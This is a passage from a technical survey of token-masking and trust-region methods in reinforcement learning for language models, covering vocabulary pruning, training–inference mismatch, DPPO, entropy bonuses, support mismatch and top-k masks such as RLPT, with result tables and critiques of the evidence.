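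Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning removes the far tail with a min-p mask, whose cut-off is e⁻¹³ (about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶) times the top token's probability. Both programs apply this rule to their own probabilities, and if a sampled token is outside the training program's set, its ratio is zero. The programs recompute the mask as the policy changes, but the gradient calculation treats it as fixed. In the running example, the cut-off would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the mask would remove the whole flat tail.

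Masking changes the goal of training, because the model now maximises the reward it earns with the mask on. Li and colleagues prove that the expected reward with and without the mask differs by at most

R × T × (1 − Z)

where R is the largest possible reward, T the length of the response and Z the smallest share of probability that the mask keeps at any step. With a reward of 1 and responses of 16,384 tokens, the bound is 0.016 if the mask never removes more than one part in a million. If it removes more than about 6 parts in 100,000 at even one step, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The paper describes Z as effectively 1 in nearly all contexts but gives no measurements of it. If that is right, the mask can hardly raise the success rate by avoiding bad tokens. Removing one part in a million at each of 16,384 steps makes every remaining response only 1.7% more likely. Any large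 benefit has to come from steadier training.

To test this, Li and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with RLOO, using 16 responses per problem and a maximum length of 16,384 tokens. Plain RLOO collapsed early, and the KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities rose sharply, even though the researchers discarded any response containing a token with a ratio below 10⁻⁴ in every run. Truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each update by the probability ratio, capped at a fixed value, left a persistent mismatch. With the mask, the divergence stayed stable throughout. The best run combined the mask with masked importance sampling, which discards samples whose ratio is out of range. Its peak score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was 26.55% above the peak of plain RLOO.

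This is good evidence that the mask can stabilize a run that would otherwise fail. The 26.55% figure is less informative, because it comes from comparing a combination of two methods with a run that collapsed. The experiment covers only one model, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs.

### Where the mismatch arises

Yu, Zhao and colleagues measured the disagreement in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). They compared a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Across about 1.5 million pairs of log-probabilities per model, the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.079 in the dense model and 0.336 in the mixture-of-experts model.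 The largest differences were 1.0 and 10.5, respectively.

Much of the gap comes from the router, because a tiny rounding error can change which experts it picks. The two programs chose different experts in an average of 3.7 out of 24 layers. The standard deviation was 0.240 where they chose the same experts in every layer and 0.457 where they chose different ones in seven or more. Even 0.240 is three times the figure for the dense model, so Yu and colleagues call routing a major amplifier of the mismatch but not its only source. Li's team had tested its mask on a dense model. Dense models have the smaller mismatch before training, but it can grow during training.

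Yu and colleagues also derive an exact version of the relationship with probability. Let d be the difference between the two programs' log-odds for a token, where the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). The probability ratio k then satisfies

k − 1 = (1 − p)(eᵈ − 1)

In their measurements, the typical size of d hardly depended on p, so in this sense the programs don't differ more on rare tokens. The same d has a larger effect on those tokens. For example, if d is 3, the ratio is 1.2 for a token with a probability of 0.99, 10.5 for one at 0.5, and 19.9 for one at 0.01. Here too, the effect at 0.5 is already about half of the maximum.

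Their fix, calibrated importance sampling, keeps the full vocabulary. It multiplies each update by the ratio but caps the ratio at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The cap is about 1.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 3.3 for one with probability 0.01. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school math problems, with three runs per method. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

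| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact ratio, no cap | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Ignore tokens with extreme ratios | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| More precise number format (FP16) | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| Calibrated cap | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

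The calibrated cap did best on all three models, but it beat the next-best method by less than a point each time. In a further test on Qwen1.5-MoE, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated cap (4.3% compared with 3.8%), but it mostly truncated unlikely ones. Average accuracy fell to 8.88, far below the starting model, though results varied widely between runs. Shrinking the updates of unlikely tokens did much more harm than leaving the mismatch uncorrected.

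Yu and colleagues did not test Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning, and unlike Li's, their uncorrected runs on short problems did not collapse. It is therefore unclear which fix would work better in long responses.

### Text that changes tokens on the way to training

The two programs can also end up with different tokens for the same text, because most words can be split into tokens in several ways. In the vocabulary of the Qwen2.5 models, "The" is one token, but a model occasionally writes it as the two tokens "T" and "he". If the training program receives only the text, it re-encodes the word as "The" and updates the model on a token that the model never sampled.

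In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) measured how much a training update changes when the same text is split into tokens differently. They computed an update from a batch of 8 responses, then split some tokens in two without changing the text or the reward, and computed the update again. With a small Qwen model learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch did. Splitting a third of the tokens moved it 0.945 times as far. Splitting the earliest suitable token in each response had 1.65 times the effect of splitting the latest.

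The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they could build up over training. Low probabilities may explain part of the effect, because a split replaces a common token with pieces the model rarely writes, and rare tokens produce larger updates.

In practice, few tokens change when a response is decoded and re-encoded. Dong and Qin measured this for four models on addition and grade-school mathematics. At most 5.2% of responses and 0.08% of tokens changed, compared with at least 3% of tokens in their experiments. Most of the changes from re-encoding also merged pieces instead of splitting tokens.

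They then ran 18 pairs of training runs on fixed responses, splitting a tenth of the tokens in one run of each pair. The run with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so even this unrealistically high rate of splitting had no clear effect on average accuracy. Developers can avoid the problem by passing the sampled tokens themselves to the training program, as several recent systems do.

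### Clipping rare and common tokens

PPO and GRPO typically clip each token's probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that a ratio is the wrong thing to limit when the vocabulary is large. If a token rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, so clipping blocks any further increase, even though less than one percentage point of probability has moved. If another token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.808, so clipping allows the change, even though 19 percentage points have moved.

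The total variation distance is a more natural measure of how far the policy has moved. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the tokens' probabilities, or equivalently, half the average of |r − 1| over sampled tokens, where r is the probability ratio. PPO in effect estimates this average from a single token, and the estimate is poor when the token is rare.

Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) directly limits how far the distribution moves. It ignores an update if the distribution has already moved too far and the update would push the sampled token's ratio further from 1. Storing the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every step would take too much memory, so Qi and colleagues use approximations. The simplest measures only the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Another tracks the 20 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. The two performed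 similarly.

DPPO lets the probabilities of rare tokens change more than PPO does, which is almost the opposite of masking the tail. With a limit of 0.1, for instance, DPPO would let the probability of the tail token in the running example rise from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 before blocking further increases, while PPO would stop it at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The probability of "So" could rise only to 0.7 under DPPO, compared with 0.72 under PPO.

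Qi and colleagues first tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually reach 100%. Methods that didn't limit the policy's movement collapsed, even at very low learning rates, as the mismatch between the sampling and training software grew. DPPO kept the mismatch small and came close to a perfect score, but it collapsed when the researchers measured movement from the training software's probabilities instead of the sampling software's. So the limit seems to work partly by containing the mismatch.

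They then looked for the updates that caused the collapse. Starting from an unstable method with no limits, they added a single rule, which ignored an update if the response scored worse than average and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This rule stabilised training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. At most 0.5% of updates had moved a token that far. A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if it started at 0.5 or higher, so the rule never applies to a tail token. In this experiment, preventing collapse required protecting tokens that had started out likely, and updates to tail tokens needed no restriction.

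The two accounts may be partly compatible. When training pushes a likely token down, the other tokens share the probability it loses. If "So" fell from 0.6 to 0.1 and the other logits stayed the same, the tail would grow from 1% to 2.25%. The growing tail could be both a result of the damage and a cause of more, and a mask might help by interrupting this process. But none of these experiments directly compared a tail mask with a limit on large falls in probability, and Qi's test of the cause used a single small model.

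Relaxing the clipping limits on rare tokens also sped up learning. When Qi and colleagues trained another small model with GRPO, the clipped tokens mostly had probabilities below 0.15. Removing both the upper and lower limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made the reward rise considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little, and removing only the lower one led to fast early progress followed by a decline.

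In five larger experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores on AIME problems. In the mixture-of-experts experiments, DPPO did better without replaying the sampling program's choice of experts during training than the other methods did with replay. These results cover several models, so they are better evidence for DPPO than the single comparison is for Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning.

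Later papers accept the criticism of ratio clipping but find shortcomings in DPPO. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that the rare tokens that clipping restricts are often exploratory. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPPO uses the same limit at every position in a response.

*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem in how DPPO decides whether an update moves the model further from the distribution it sampled from. DPPO checks only the sampled token, but an update changes every token's probability. Suppose that since sampling, "So" has risen from 0.6 to 0.72, "Thus" has fallen from 0.3 to 0.17, and "But" has risen from 0.09 to 0.10. If the next sample rewards "But", DPPO may block the update because it would move that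 token's probability further from its original value. But raising "But" mainly takes probability from "So", which brings the overall distribution closer to the original. The paper derives a formula that predicts the direction of the overall change, and reports better training with it across several model sizes and levels of numerical precision.

Computing the KL penalty raises a similar memory problem. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) computes the penalty exactly for the k most likely tokens and adds one token sampled from the rest, weighted so that the estimate is correct on average. This keeps the whole vocabulary in the penalty with little extra memory. Together with a reference model that slowly follows the policy, this estimate raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. The result doesn't show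 how much each change contributed.

### Entropy bonuses

As training concentrates probability on a few tokens, the model tries fewer alternatives and may stop improving. A traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective. It has worked well in games and robot control. However, *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) notes that it brings little or no gain for language models and that GRPO and similar methods usually omit it.

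The size of the vocabulary helps explain why. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the running example, the tail would then have 99.99% of the probability. At the start, the tail has 1% of the probability but accounts for 15% of the entropy. Moving one percentage point from "So" to the tail raises the entropy by about 0.145, while moving it to "But" raises it by only 0.018. So the bonus increases about eight times as much when probability spreads over 50,000 mostly useless tokens as when it moves to a sensible alternative.

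Shen proves an upper bound on how far a policy trained with the bonus can fall short of the best one. Part of the bound is a bias of

λ(H log V − log N)

where λ is the weight of the bonus, H the length of the response, V the size of the vocabulary and N the number of optimal responses. The bias grows with length and vocabulary and shrinks when more responses are optimal. As a forecast it is far too pessimistic. With λ = 0.002, 3,072 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the first term alone is about 73, although the reward in such tasks is at most 1. The vocabulary also enters only through its logarithm, so cutting it from 150,000 tokens to 1,000 would reduce that term by about 42%, whereas halving the length would reduce it by half.

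In a simulation with 100,000 actions, the ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when fewer than 5 were. A bonus computed on a reduced set of actions helped in both cases.

Shen's method, AEnt, applies this to language models. It computes the entropy over only the more likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities, and adjusts the weight of the bonus to keep the entropy within a chosen range. The model still samples from the whole vocabulary. Shen trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks, with the averages shown below.

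| Method | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with ordinary entropy bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| AEnt | 46.8% | 64.4% |

AEnt also matched GRPO's best score with less computation, in 35 GPU-hours instead of 57 for the first model and 186 instead of 237 for the second. The gains are modest, and Shen chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on these same benchmarks. It is also unclear how much of the gains comes from leaving out the tail. By the paper's definition, AEnt leaves out only the bottom third or quarter of the tokens, which would still keep 100,000 or more in a vocabulary of 150,000. Adjusting the weight doesn't seem to explain the gains either, because the scores were similar when Shen kept the weight constant.

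*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) proposes a much tighter restriction, called SIREN. It computes the entropy over a top-p set of tokens, and only at the positions where the model is most uncertain. It aims to keep the entropy near its initial level instead of maximising it. The paper argues that an ordinary entropy bonus, applied to every token in the vocabulary at every position of a long response, can make the entropy explode.

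## How can the model's own probabilities decide which tokens are allowed?

Nobody can list in advance which tokens make sense at every point in every text, but a pretrained language model already ranks them. AEnt uses that ranking to choose which tokens count towards the entropy bonus, and still lets the model write anything. Other methods use it to choose which tokens the model may write, and they all rely on the same masked softmax. If the policy gives the allowed tokens a total probability of Z, the masked policy π̃ is

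π̃_a = π_a / Z for an allowed token a, and 0 for any other token

The software sets the logits of the excluded tokens to minus infinity before it applies the softmax. The methods differ in which model supplies the list of allowed tokens, and in whether they use the list in the training update or only in sampling. The second difference can determine whether training collapses.

### A mask from a fixed model

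*Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe et al., 2021) introduced TrufLL, a method for teaching a model to write by reinforcement learning alone, starting from random weights. Such a model almost never produces a sentence that earns a reward, so TrufLL uses a second, pretrained language model to limit its choices. At each step, the pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. A rule then uses these probabilities to choose the allowed words, for example by keeping every word above a threshold. The learner computes its own probabilities, rescales them over the allowed words and samples one. PPO then updates the learner using the same masked probabilities. The pretrained model doesn't change during training, so this is a fixed mask.

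Suppose the pretrained model gives the probabilities in the running example, the threshold is 0.05, and the untrained learner assigns equal probability to all 50,003 tokens. The mask keeps "So", "Thus" and "But", and the learner picks each a third of the time. The mask tells the learner which tokens the pretrained model finds plausible but not their relative probabilities, so the learner has to learn from the reward which ones to favor.

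The task was to write a question that fits a given image and answer. The learner earned a reward if a separate question-answering model, given the image and the question, produced the intended answer. There were two datasets: CLEVR, which has pictures of simple geometric objects and a vocabulary of 86 words, and VQAv2, which has photographs and a vocabulary of 14,810 words. The table shows the share of questions that led to the intended answer.

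| Method | CLEVR | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no mask | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| From scratch, KL penalty towards a model trained on the task's questions | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| From scratch, KL penalty towards an outside model | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| TrufLL, mask from the model trained on the task's questions | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| TrufLL, mask from the outside model | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Supervised training on the task's questions | 0.30 | 0.38 |
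| The same, then reinforcement learning without a mask | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The mask made learning possible, while a KL penalty towards the same model helped little or not at all. A penalty makes odd words less rewarding, but the learner still has to find the sensible ones by sampling. Vocabulary size was only part of the difficulty, since the learner without a mask also failed on CLEVR, where 86 words still allow about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible ten-word questions.

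These results are mainly of historical interest because today's developers start from a pretrained policy and rarely face the problem that TrufLL solved. The method also used some task data. For VQAv2, the outside model was GPT-2, and its prompt contained 100 questions from the dataset. The question-answering model was trained on data from the same dataset. On CLEVR, the learner tended to write nearly the same question every time it saw the same image and answer.

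### A mask that follows the policy

A fixed mask can't take account of anything the policy learns. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, therefore took the mask from a copy of the policy and refreshed the copy at regular intervals. They suspected that the size of the action space was a core cause of unstable training. Their algorithm, natural language policy optimization (NLPO), adds three steps to PPO:

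1. For each token, the copy computes its probabilities, and a top-p rule turns them into a list of allowed tokens.
2. The current policy sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, rescales the rest and samples.
3. After a set number of updates, the current policy replaces the copy.

For example, suppose the copy has the probabilities of the running example and p is 0.9, so the list contains "So" and "Thus". Since the last refresh, training has changed the current policy's probabilities to 0.5 for "So", 0.3 for "Thus" and 0.19 for "But", perhaps because this state shares parameters with others. The model still can't write "But", and picks "So" with probability 0.625 and "Thus" with probability 0.375. At the next refresh, "So" and "Thus" add up to only 0.8, so "But" joins the list.

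Ramamurthy and colleagues tested NLPO on seven tasks, including summarisation, translation and dialogue, with models of 117 and 220 million parameters. When both algorithms started from a supervised model, NLPO beat PPO on all seven tasks by automatic measures and on all five tasks that human raters judged. They attribute this to the mask, which constrains the policy using what it has recently learned, whereas the KL penalty always compares the policy with the original model. They also present the mask as a way to counter reward hacking.

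The advantage was small on the task where they varied the mask, which was to continue a film review as positively as possible. A classifier scored the sentiment from 0 to 1.

| Method | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.489 |
| PPO, no mask | 0.602 |
| NLPO, p = 0.9 | 0.611 |
| NLPO, p = 0.5 | 0.588 |
| NLPO, p = 0.1 | 0.579 |
| Supervised training, then PPO | 0.626 |
| Supervised training, then NLPO | 0.620 |

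The best mask added 0.009, and the tighter masks did worse than no mask. At p = 0.1, the list of allowed tokens shrinks to one whenever the most likely token has at least 10% of the probability, so the model can hardly explore. After supervised training, PPO had a higher sentiment score than NLPO, but NLPO's text was slightly more natural by the paper's measure.

Ramamurthy and colleagues also found that a model has to sample the same way in training and testing. Otherwise, it earned high rewards in training but scored poorly in testing, especially in translation.

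### Support mismatch

TrufLL masks both the sampling and the update. The published pseudocode for NLPO masks only the sampling, and computes the update from the policy's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. This creates a support mismatch, where the update changes the probabilities of tokens that the model could not have sampled. A developer can accidentally create the same mismatch by turning on top-k or top-p in the sampling software.

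The consequences follow from the update A(e_a − π). Under masked sampling, an excluded token k never comes up, so its entry in e_a is always 0. The expected change to its logit is therefore

−π_k Ā

where Ā is the average advantage of the tokens sampled in that state. Without a mask, the model would sample k with probability π_k, and the expected change would be π_k(A_k − Ā), where A_k is the advantage of k itself and Ā averages over the whole vocabulary. The rewards for k would then balance the second term. Masked sampling removes the first term and leaves the second. If the sampled tokens did worse than average, Ā is negative and every excluded token's logit rises, although nobody has tried any of them. If the sampled tokens did better than average, the logits of the excluded tokens fall, again without evidence.

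The effect persists in GRPO even though advantages add up to zero within a group, because the responses to a question soon diverge. After that, each response is usually the only one to visit its states, so Ā is that response's own advantage. If one response in four is right, the probabilities of untried tokens rise along the three wrong responses and fall along the right one. When every token counts equally in the update and wrong responses are longer than right ones, each wrong response also raises these probabilities at more steps than a right one lowers them.

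In the running example, suppose a top-k mask with k = 2 allows only "So" and "Thus", and both have an advantage of −1. Without a mask, equal advantages for all tokens would change nothing on average. If the mask is applied only during sampling, the average update lowers the logit of "So" by 0.067 and that of "Thus" by 0.033, and raises that of "But" by 0.09. Each such update increases the probability of "But" by about 13% of its value, and that of each tail token by about 4%. If the mask also allows "But", the tail grows by only 0.5%. Updates in practice are far smaller, but the proportions still apply. The mismatch depends on how much probability the mask removes, and it affects the fairly likely tokens just outside the mask more than the far tail.

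Masking can also distort PPO's probability ratio. If the software divides the training policy's full-vocabulary probability by the masked probability at which the token was sampled, the ratio starts at Z (0.9 in the example with two allowed tokens) instead of 1. In a state where the mask keeps only 75% of the probability, the ratio starts at 0.75, below the usual lower clipping limit of 0.8. Clipping would then remove the gradient for every worse-than-average token sampled there, even in the first update. Many programs instead compute both probabilities over the full vocabulary, so the ratio starts at 1 but doesn't correct for the masked sampling.

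Multiplying each update by π_a/π̃_a doesn't fix this either. That weight equals Z for every allowed token, so the expected change to an excluded token becomes −Zπ_kĀ, which is smaller but has the same sign. As *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on training with samples from older policies, explains, reweighting can turn samples from one distribution into estimates about another only if every outcome possible under the second is also possible under the first, and that condition fails here.

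Martin and colleagues had run into the problem in 2021. They wanted a learner that no longer needed the mask after training, so they masked the sampling, computed the update over the whole vocabulary and multiplied it by the ratio. This worked fairly well on CLEVR, where the score without the mask was 0.50, compared with 0.56 for ordinary TrufLL, and the learner gave 96% of its probability to words that the mask would have allowed. On VQAv2 the score fell from 0.35 to 0.07, and the learner gave the allowed words only 8%. A very small ratio may explain the drop. With the threshold of 0.005 from the main VQAv2 experiment, fewer than 200 of the 14,810 words can pass the mask. A learner that starts out nearly uniform gives them less than 1.4% of its probability, so the ratio shrinks every useful update to less than 1.4% of its size.

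The remedy is to use the masked probabilities in the update too, so that it becomes A(e_a − π̃). Since π̃_k is 0 for an excluded token k, the update doesn't directly change that token's logit, though the logit can still change through parameters it shares with other tokens. For an allowed token, the expected change is π̃_a(A_a − Ā), which is the ordinary policy gradient for the masked policy. The probability ratio starts at 1 again because its numerator and denominator use the same list of allowed tokens. Training improves the masked policy, which is a reason to keep a similar mask on when people use the model.

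### Storing the mask in large training runs

To reuse a mask, the training program needs the exact set of tokens that the sampling program allowed. Recomputing that set isn't safe, because the policy changes between updates and the two programs compute slightly different probabilities even for the same policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a method called Keep Sampling Mask, in which the sampling program records which tokens survived truncation at each step and the training program applies that record to the current policy's logits. DeepSeek uses truncation to keep extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets. The paper reports that truncating only during sampling destabilises training, because the action spaces no longer match, and that top-p sampling with the stored mask helped keep the model's language consistent. It doesn't give separate scores with and without the mask.

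Microsoft AI (2026) adopted DeepSeek's method for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, which has a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for any one token. Its developers sampled with top-p at 0.97. When they computed updates over tokens outside the sampled set, training could diverge within a few steps. Reusing the mask substantially reduced the divergence between the sampling and training policies. The developers reported this without a controlled comparison, but their run was much larger than any of the academic experiments.

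The speed of that failure is surprising, since a top-p mask of 0.97 never removes more than 3% of the probability. One possible explanation is that the effect compounds. As excluded tokens become more likely, some enter the allowed set, the model writes more bad responses, and those responses raise the probability of still more untried tokens. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

The main drawback of recording which tokens were allowed is the storage required. For a vocabulary of 128,000, a record with one bit per token takes 16 kilobytes at each step. MAI-Thinking-1 produced responses of up to 128,000 tokens, and a record for a response of that length would take about 2 gigabytes. A list of the allowed tokens is much shorter when only a few pass, but it grows when the model spreads its probability over many tokens or p is high. Microsoft AI found that a larger p improved exploration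 but increased the amount of mask data to transfer, and settled on 0.97 as a compromise. Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning avoids storing and transferring masks by letting each program compute its own, so the two programs can allow different tokens.

A stored top-p mask with p = 0.97 allows only the most likely token wherever that token has at least 97% of the probability. The token's masked probability is then 1 whatever the parameters are, so e_a − π̃ is zero and the model learns nothing from that step, even if the response was wrong. With a top-k mask of two or more tokens, such updates are small but not zero. However, top-k doesn't limit how much probability it removes. If 20 tokens are equally likely, k = 4 excludes 80% of the probability, while top-p at 0.97 keeps all 20.

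Developers can also avoid the mismatch by not truncating. *Stale but Stable* gives the equation for the stored mask but uses this simpler option in its experiments, with temperature and top-p both set to 1 and top-k switched off. The KL divergence between the two programs' policies stayed around 0.001. Sampling from the full vocabulary needs no stored mask and keeps every token available, but it lets tail tokens into long responses. The paper doesn't compare the scores of the two options.

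### Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens

Pang and colleagues built a training method, Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens (RLPT), around a stored top-k mask and measured what the mask contributes. At each step, the sampling policy ranks all tokens, and the K most likely ones become the allowed set, with K = 4 as the default. The model samples from the masked policy, and the software stores the set. During the update, the training program applies the stored set to the current policy's logits, so both probabilities in the probability ratio are masked. This is an updated mask because each round of sampling produces new sets, but it stays the same for all the updates made from one batch.

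Allowing only four tokens out of a vocabulary of more than 50,000 is a severe restriction. The check on whether it leaves room for correct answers used two sets of correct solutions, one from the datasets and one written by Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of their tokens that the model ranked within its top K for grade-school mathematics, programming and general instructions.

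| K | Dataset: math | Dataset: code | Dataset: general | Model: math | Model: code | Model: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 83.0 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 93.2 |
| 4 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 91.0 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| 8 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the 32-billion-parameter version, coverage of the dataset solutions was 0.2 to 0.8 points higher, and every token of the model's own correct answers was in the top four. Pang and colleagues conclude that the mask leaves the solution space intact and so doesn't limit performance.

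That claim goes further than the figures support. A solution is only available if the mask allows every one of its tokens. If misses fell independently, a 100-token dataset solution in mathematics would survive a top-4 mask less than 1% of the time, and a top-32 mask about 45% of the time. The model could often word the same solution differently, so the mask doesn't necessarily block most problems, but coverage per token is a weak guarantee that a solution remains available. The figures for the model's own answers are higher partly because a model that samples from its own distribution seldom picks a token ranked ninth or lower. Those figures show what the model needs for problems it can already solve. The paper acknowledges that the missing tokens could be necessary for complex reasoning.

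Pang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps with and without the mask, using GRPO and DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that sets separate upper and lower clipping limits and skips questions whose responses all get the same score. Datacom and Wireless are question sets about telecommunications.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with RLPT | DAPO | DAPO with RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
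| Math-17k | 25.2 | 34.7 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 39.7 |
| AIME-24 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| AIME-25 | 16.7 | 19.3 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 20.7 |
| Datacom | 55.65 | 50.87 | 51.30 | 54.43 | 54.78 |
| Wireless | 50.87 | 52.17 | 55.65 | 49.57 | 50.43 |
| OpenR1-Code | 40.89 | 40.18 | 40.92 | 39.87 | 39.01 |
| Average | 34.34 | 36.20 | 37.91 | 36.38 | 37.32 |

The clearest gains are on Math-17k, 3.6 points with GRPO and 3.3 with DAPO, though a 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.3 points there. The AIME results are too coarse to show much, because each competition has only 30 problems and the 3.3-point gain on AIME-24 is equivalent to solving one more. With GRPO, the mask helped on AIME-24 and hurt on AIME-25, and with DAPO it was the other way round. On Datacom, all four trained models did worse than the untrained one, and on the programming set none of the methods made much difference.

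The mask also made the gradients smaller and steadier, while plain GRPO had occasional spikes. Pang and colleagues attribute this to lower variance, but their proof assumes that the masked tokens have negligible total probability, and removing such tokens barely changes the variance. A mask that keeps only four tokens can remove much more probability when the model is unsure, and it also changes which responses the model writes. Either effect could contribute to the smaller, steadier gradients.

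This first version of the paper doesn't separate the effects of sampling from fewer tokens and using the mask in the update. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning focuses on support mismatch and addresses this gap. In its abstract, Pang and colleagues report consistent gains over GRPO on mathematical benchmarks across several random seeds. Based on ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time, they attribute the improvement to the matched support and not to top-k sampling alone. This fits the derivation above and the experience of Microsoft AI.

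The first version includes two other experiments on how to choose the allowed set. In one, Pang and colleagues trained a small separate network to pick the allowed tokens from representations of the context and the candidates. They pretrained this selector on general questions and answers. With it, accuracy on Math-17k stopped improving at about 25%, no better than the untrained model, while RLPT reached about 40%. They attribute this to the selector's random starting weights, which contain none of the language model's knowledge. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka's word predictor had worked well in translation, but it had learned from reference translations for the task itself. The comparison suggests that a separate selector needs training data much closer to the task, and that the model's own ranking is a simple substitute when no such data is available.

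In the other experiment, they compared K = 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Math-17k. Final accuracy was best at K = 4 and fell back towards the unmasked result at K = 32. They take this as a sign that a larger set brings back noise from the vocabulary. But tokens ranked 5th to 32nd are often reasonable alternatives. A smaller K also concentrates sampling on the model's most probable tokens, much as a lower temperature does, which may explain part of the gain.

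### Should the mask widen during training?

A narrow mask might help the model early in training but hinder it later, once it has learned enough to use less obvious tokens. Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on a 4-billion-parameter Llama model learning to solve programming problems. They chose problems that the model had solved at most twice in five attempts, sampled eight responses to each, and gave a reward only if the program passed every test. Their schedule let the model choose from 10 tokens at each step until it had written 50 million tokens in total, then from 20 until it had written 100 million, and from the whole vocabulary after that.

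They compared the schedule with three fixed settings at a budget of 150 million tokens. Each setting had three runs. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct answers on 300 validation problems.

| Tokens allowed in sampling | Run A | Run B | Run C | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 20.95 | 15.95 | 18.14 | 18.34 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 23.17 | 22.77 | 18.52 | 21.49 | 2.58 |
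| 20 | 21.90 | 23.83 | 24.33 | 23.35 | 1.28 |
| 10, then 20, then whole vocabulary | 25.29 | 24.10 | 20.47 | 23.29 | 2.51 |

Every run with 20 tokens beat every run with the whole vocabulary. If the two settings were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in twenty. The scores of the 10-token runs overlap with those of both other groups. The schedule beat the 10-token setting in all three runs, by 1.8 points on average. This is the fairest comparison in the study, because each pair of runs shared the same first 50 million tokens. The schedule did no better than keeping 20 tokens throughout.

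All of these figures are estimates, because the researchers tested the models only occasionally and interpolated linearly between the results. In one run, the tests on either side of 150 million tokens were 117 million tokens apart. The standard deviations don't include the uncertainty from interpolation. When the researchers repeated two of the three 10-token continuations from their earlier starting points, the mean for that setting rose from 21.49 to 22.97, a change equal to most of the gap between that setting and the schedule. In a single comparison on 300 separate test problems, the schedule and the 10-token setting both scored 23.87%, and a full-vocabulary model scored 23.07%.

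The follow-up runs also tested each change in the schedule separately.

| Continuation of the 10-token runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens throughout | 22.97 | 3.94 |
| 20 tokens from 50 million | 21.41 | 2.78 |
| Whole vocabulary from 100 million | 24.23 | 1.42 |
| Both changes | 23.35 | 2.54 |

Allowing the whole vocabulary late in training looked best, but it beat continuing with 10 tokens in only two of the three runs. Switching from 10 tokens to 20 appeared to hurt, although 20 had been the best fixed setting. These differences are probably mostly noise.

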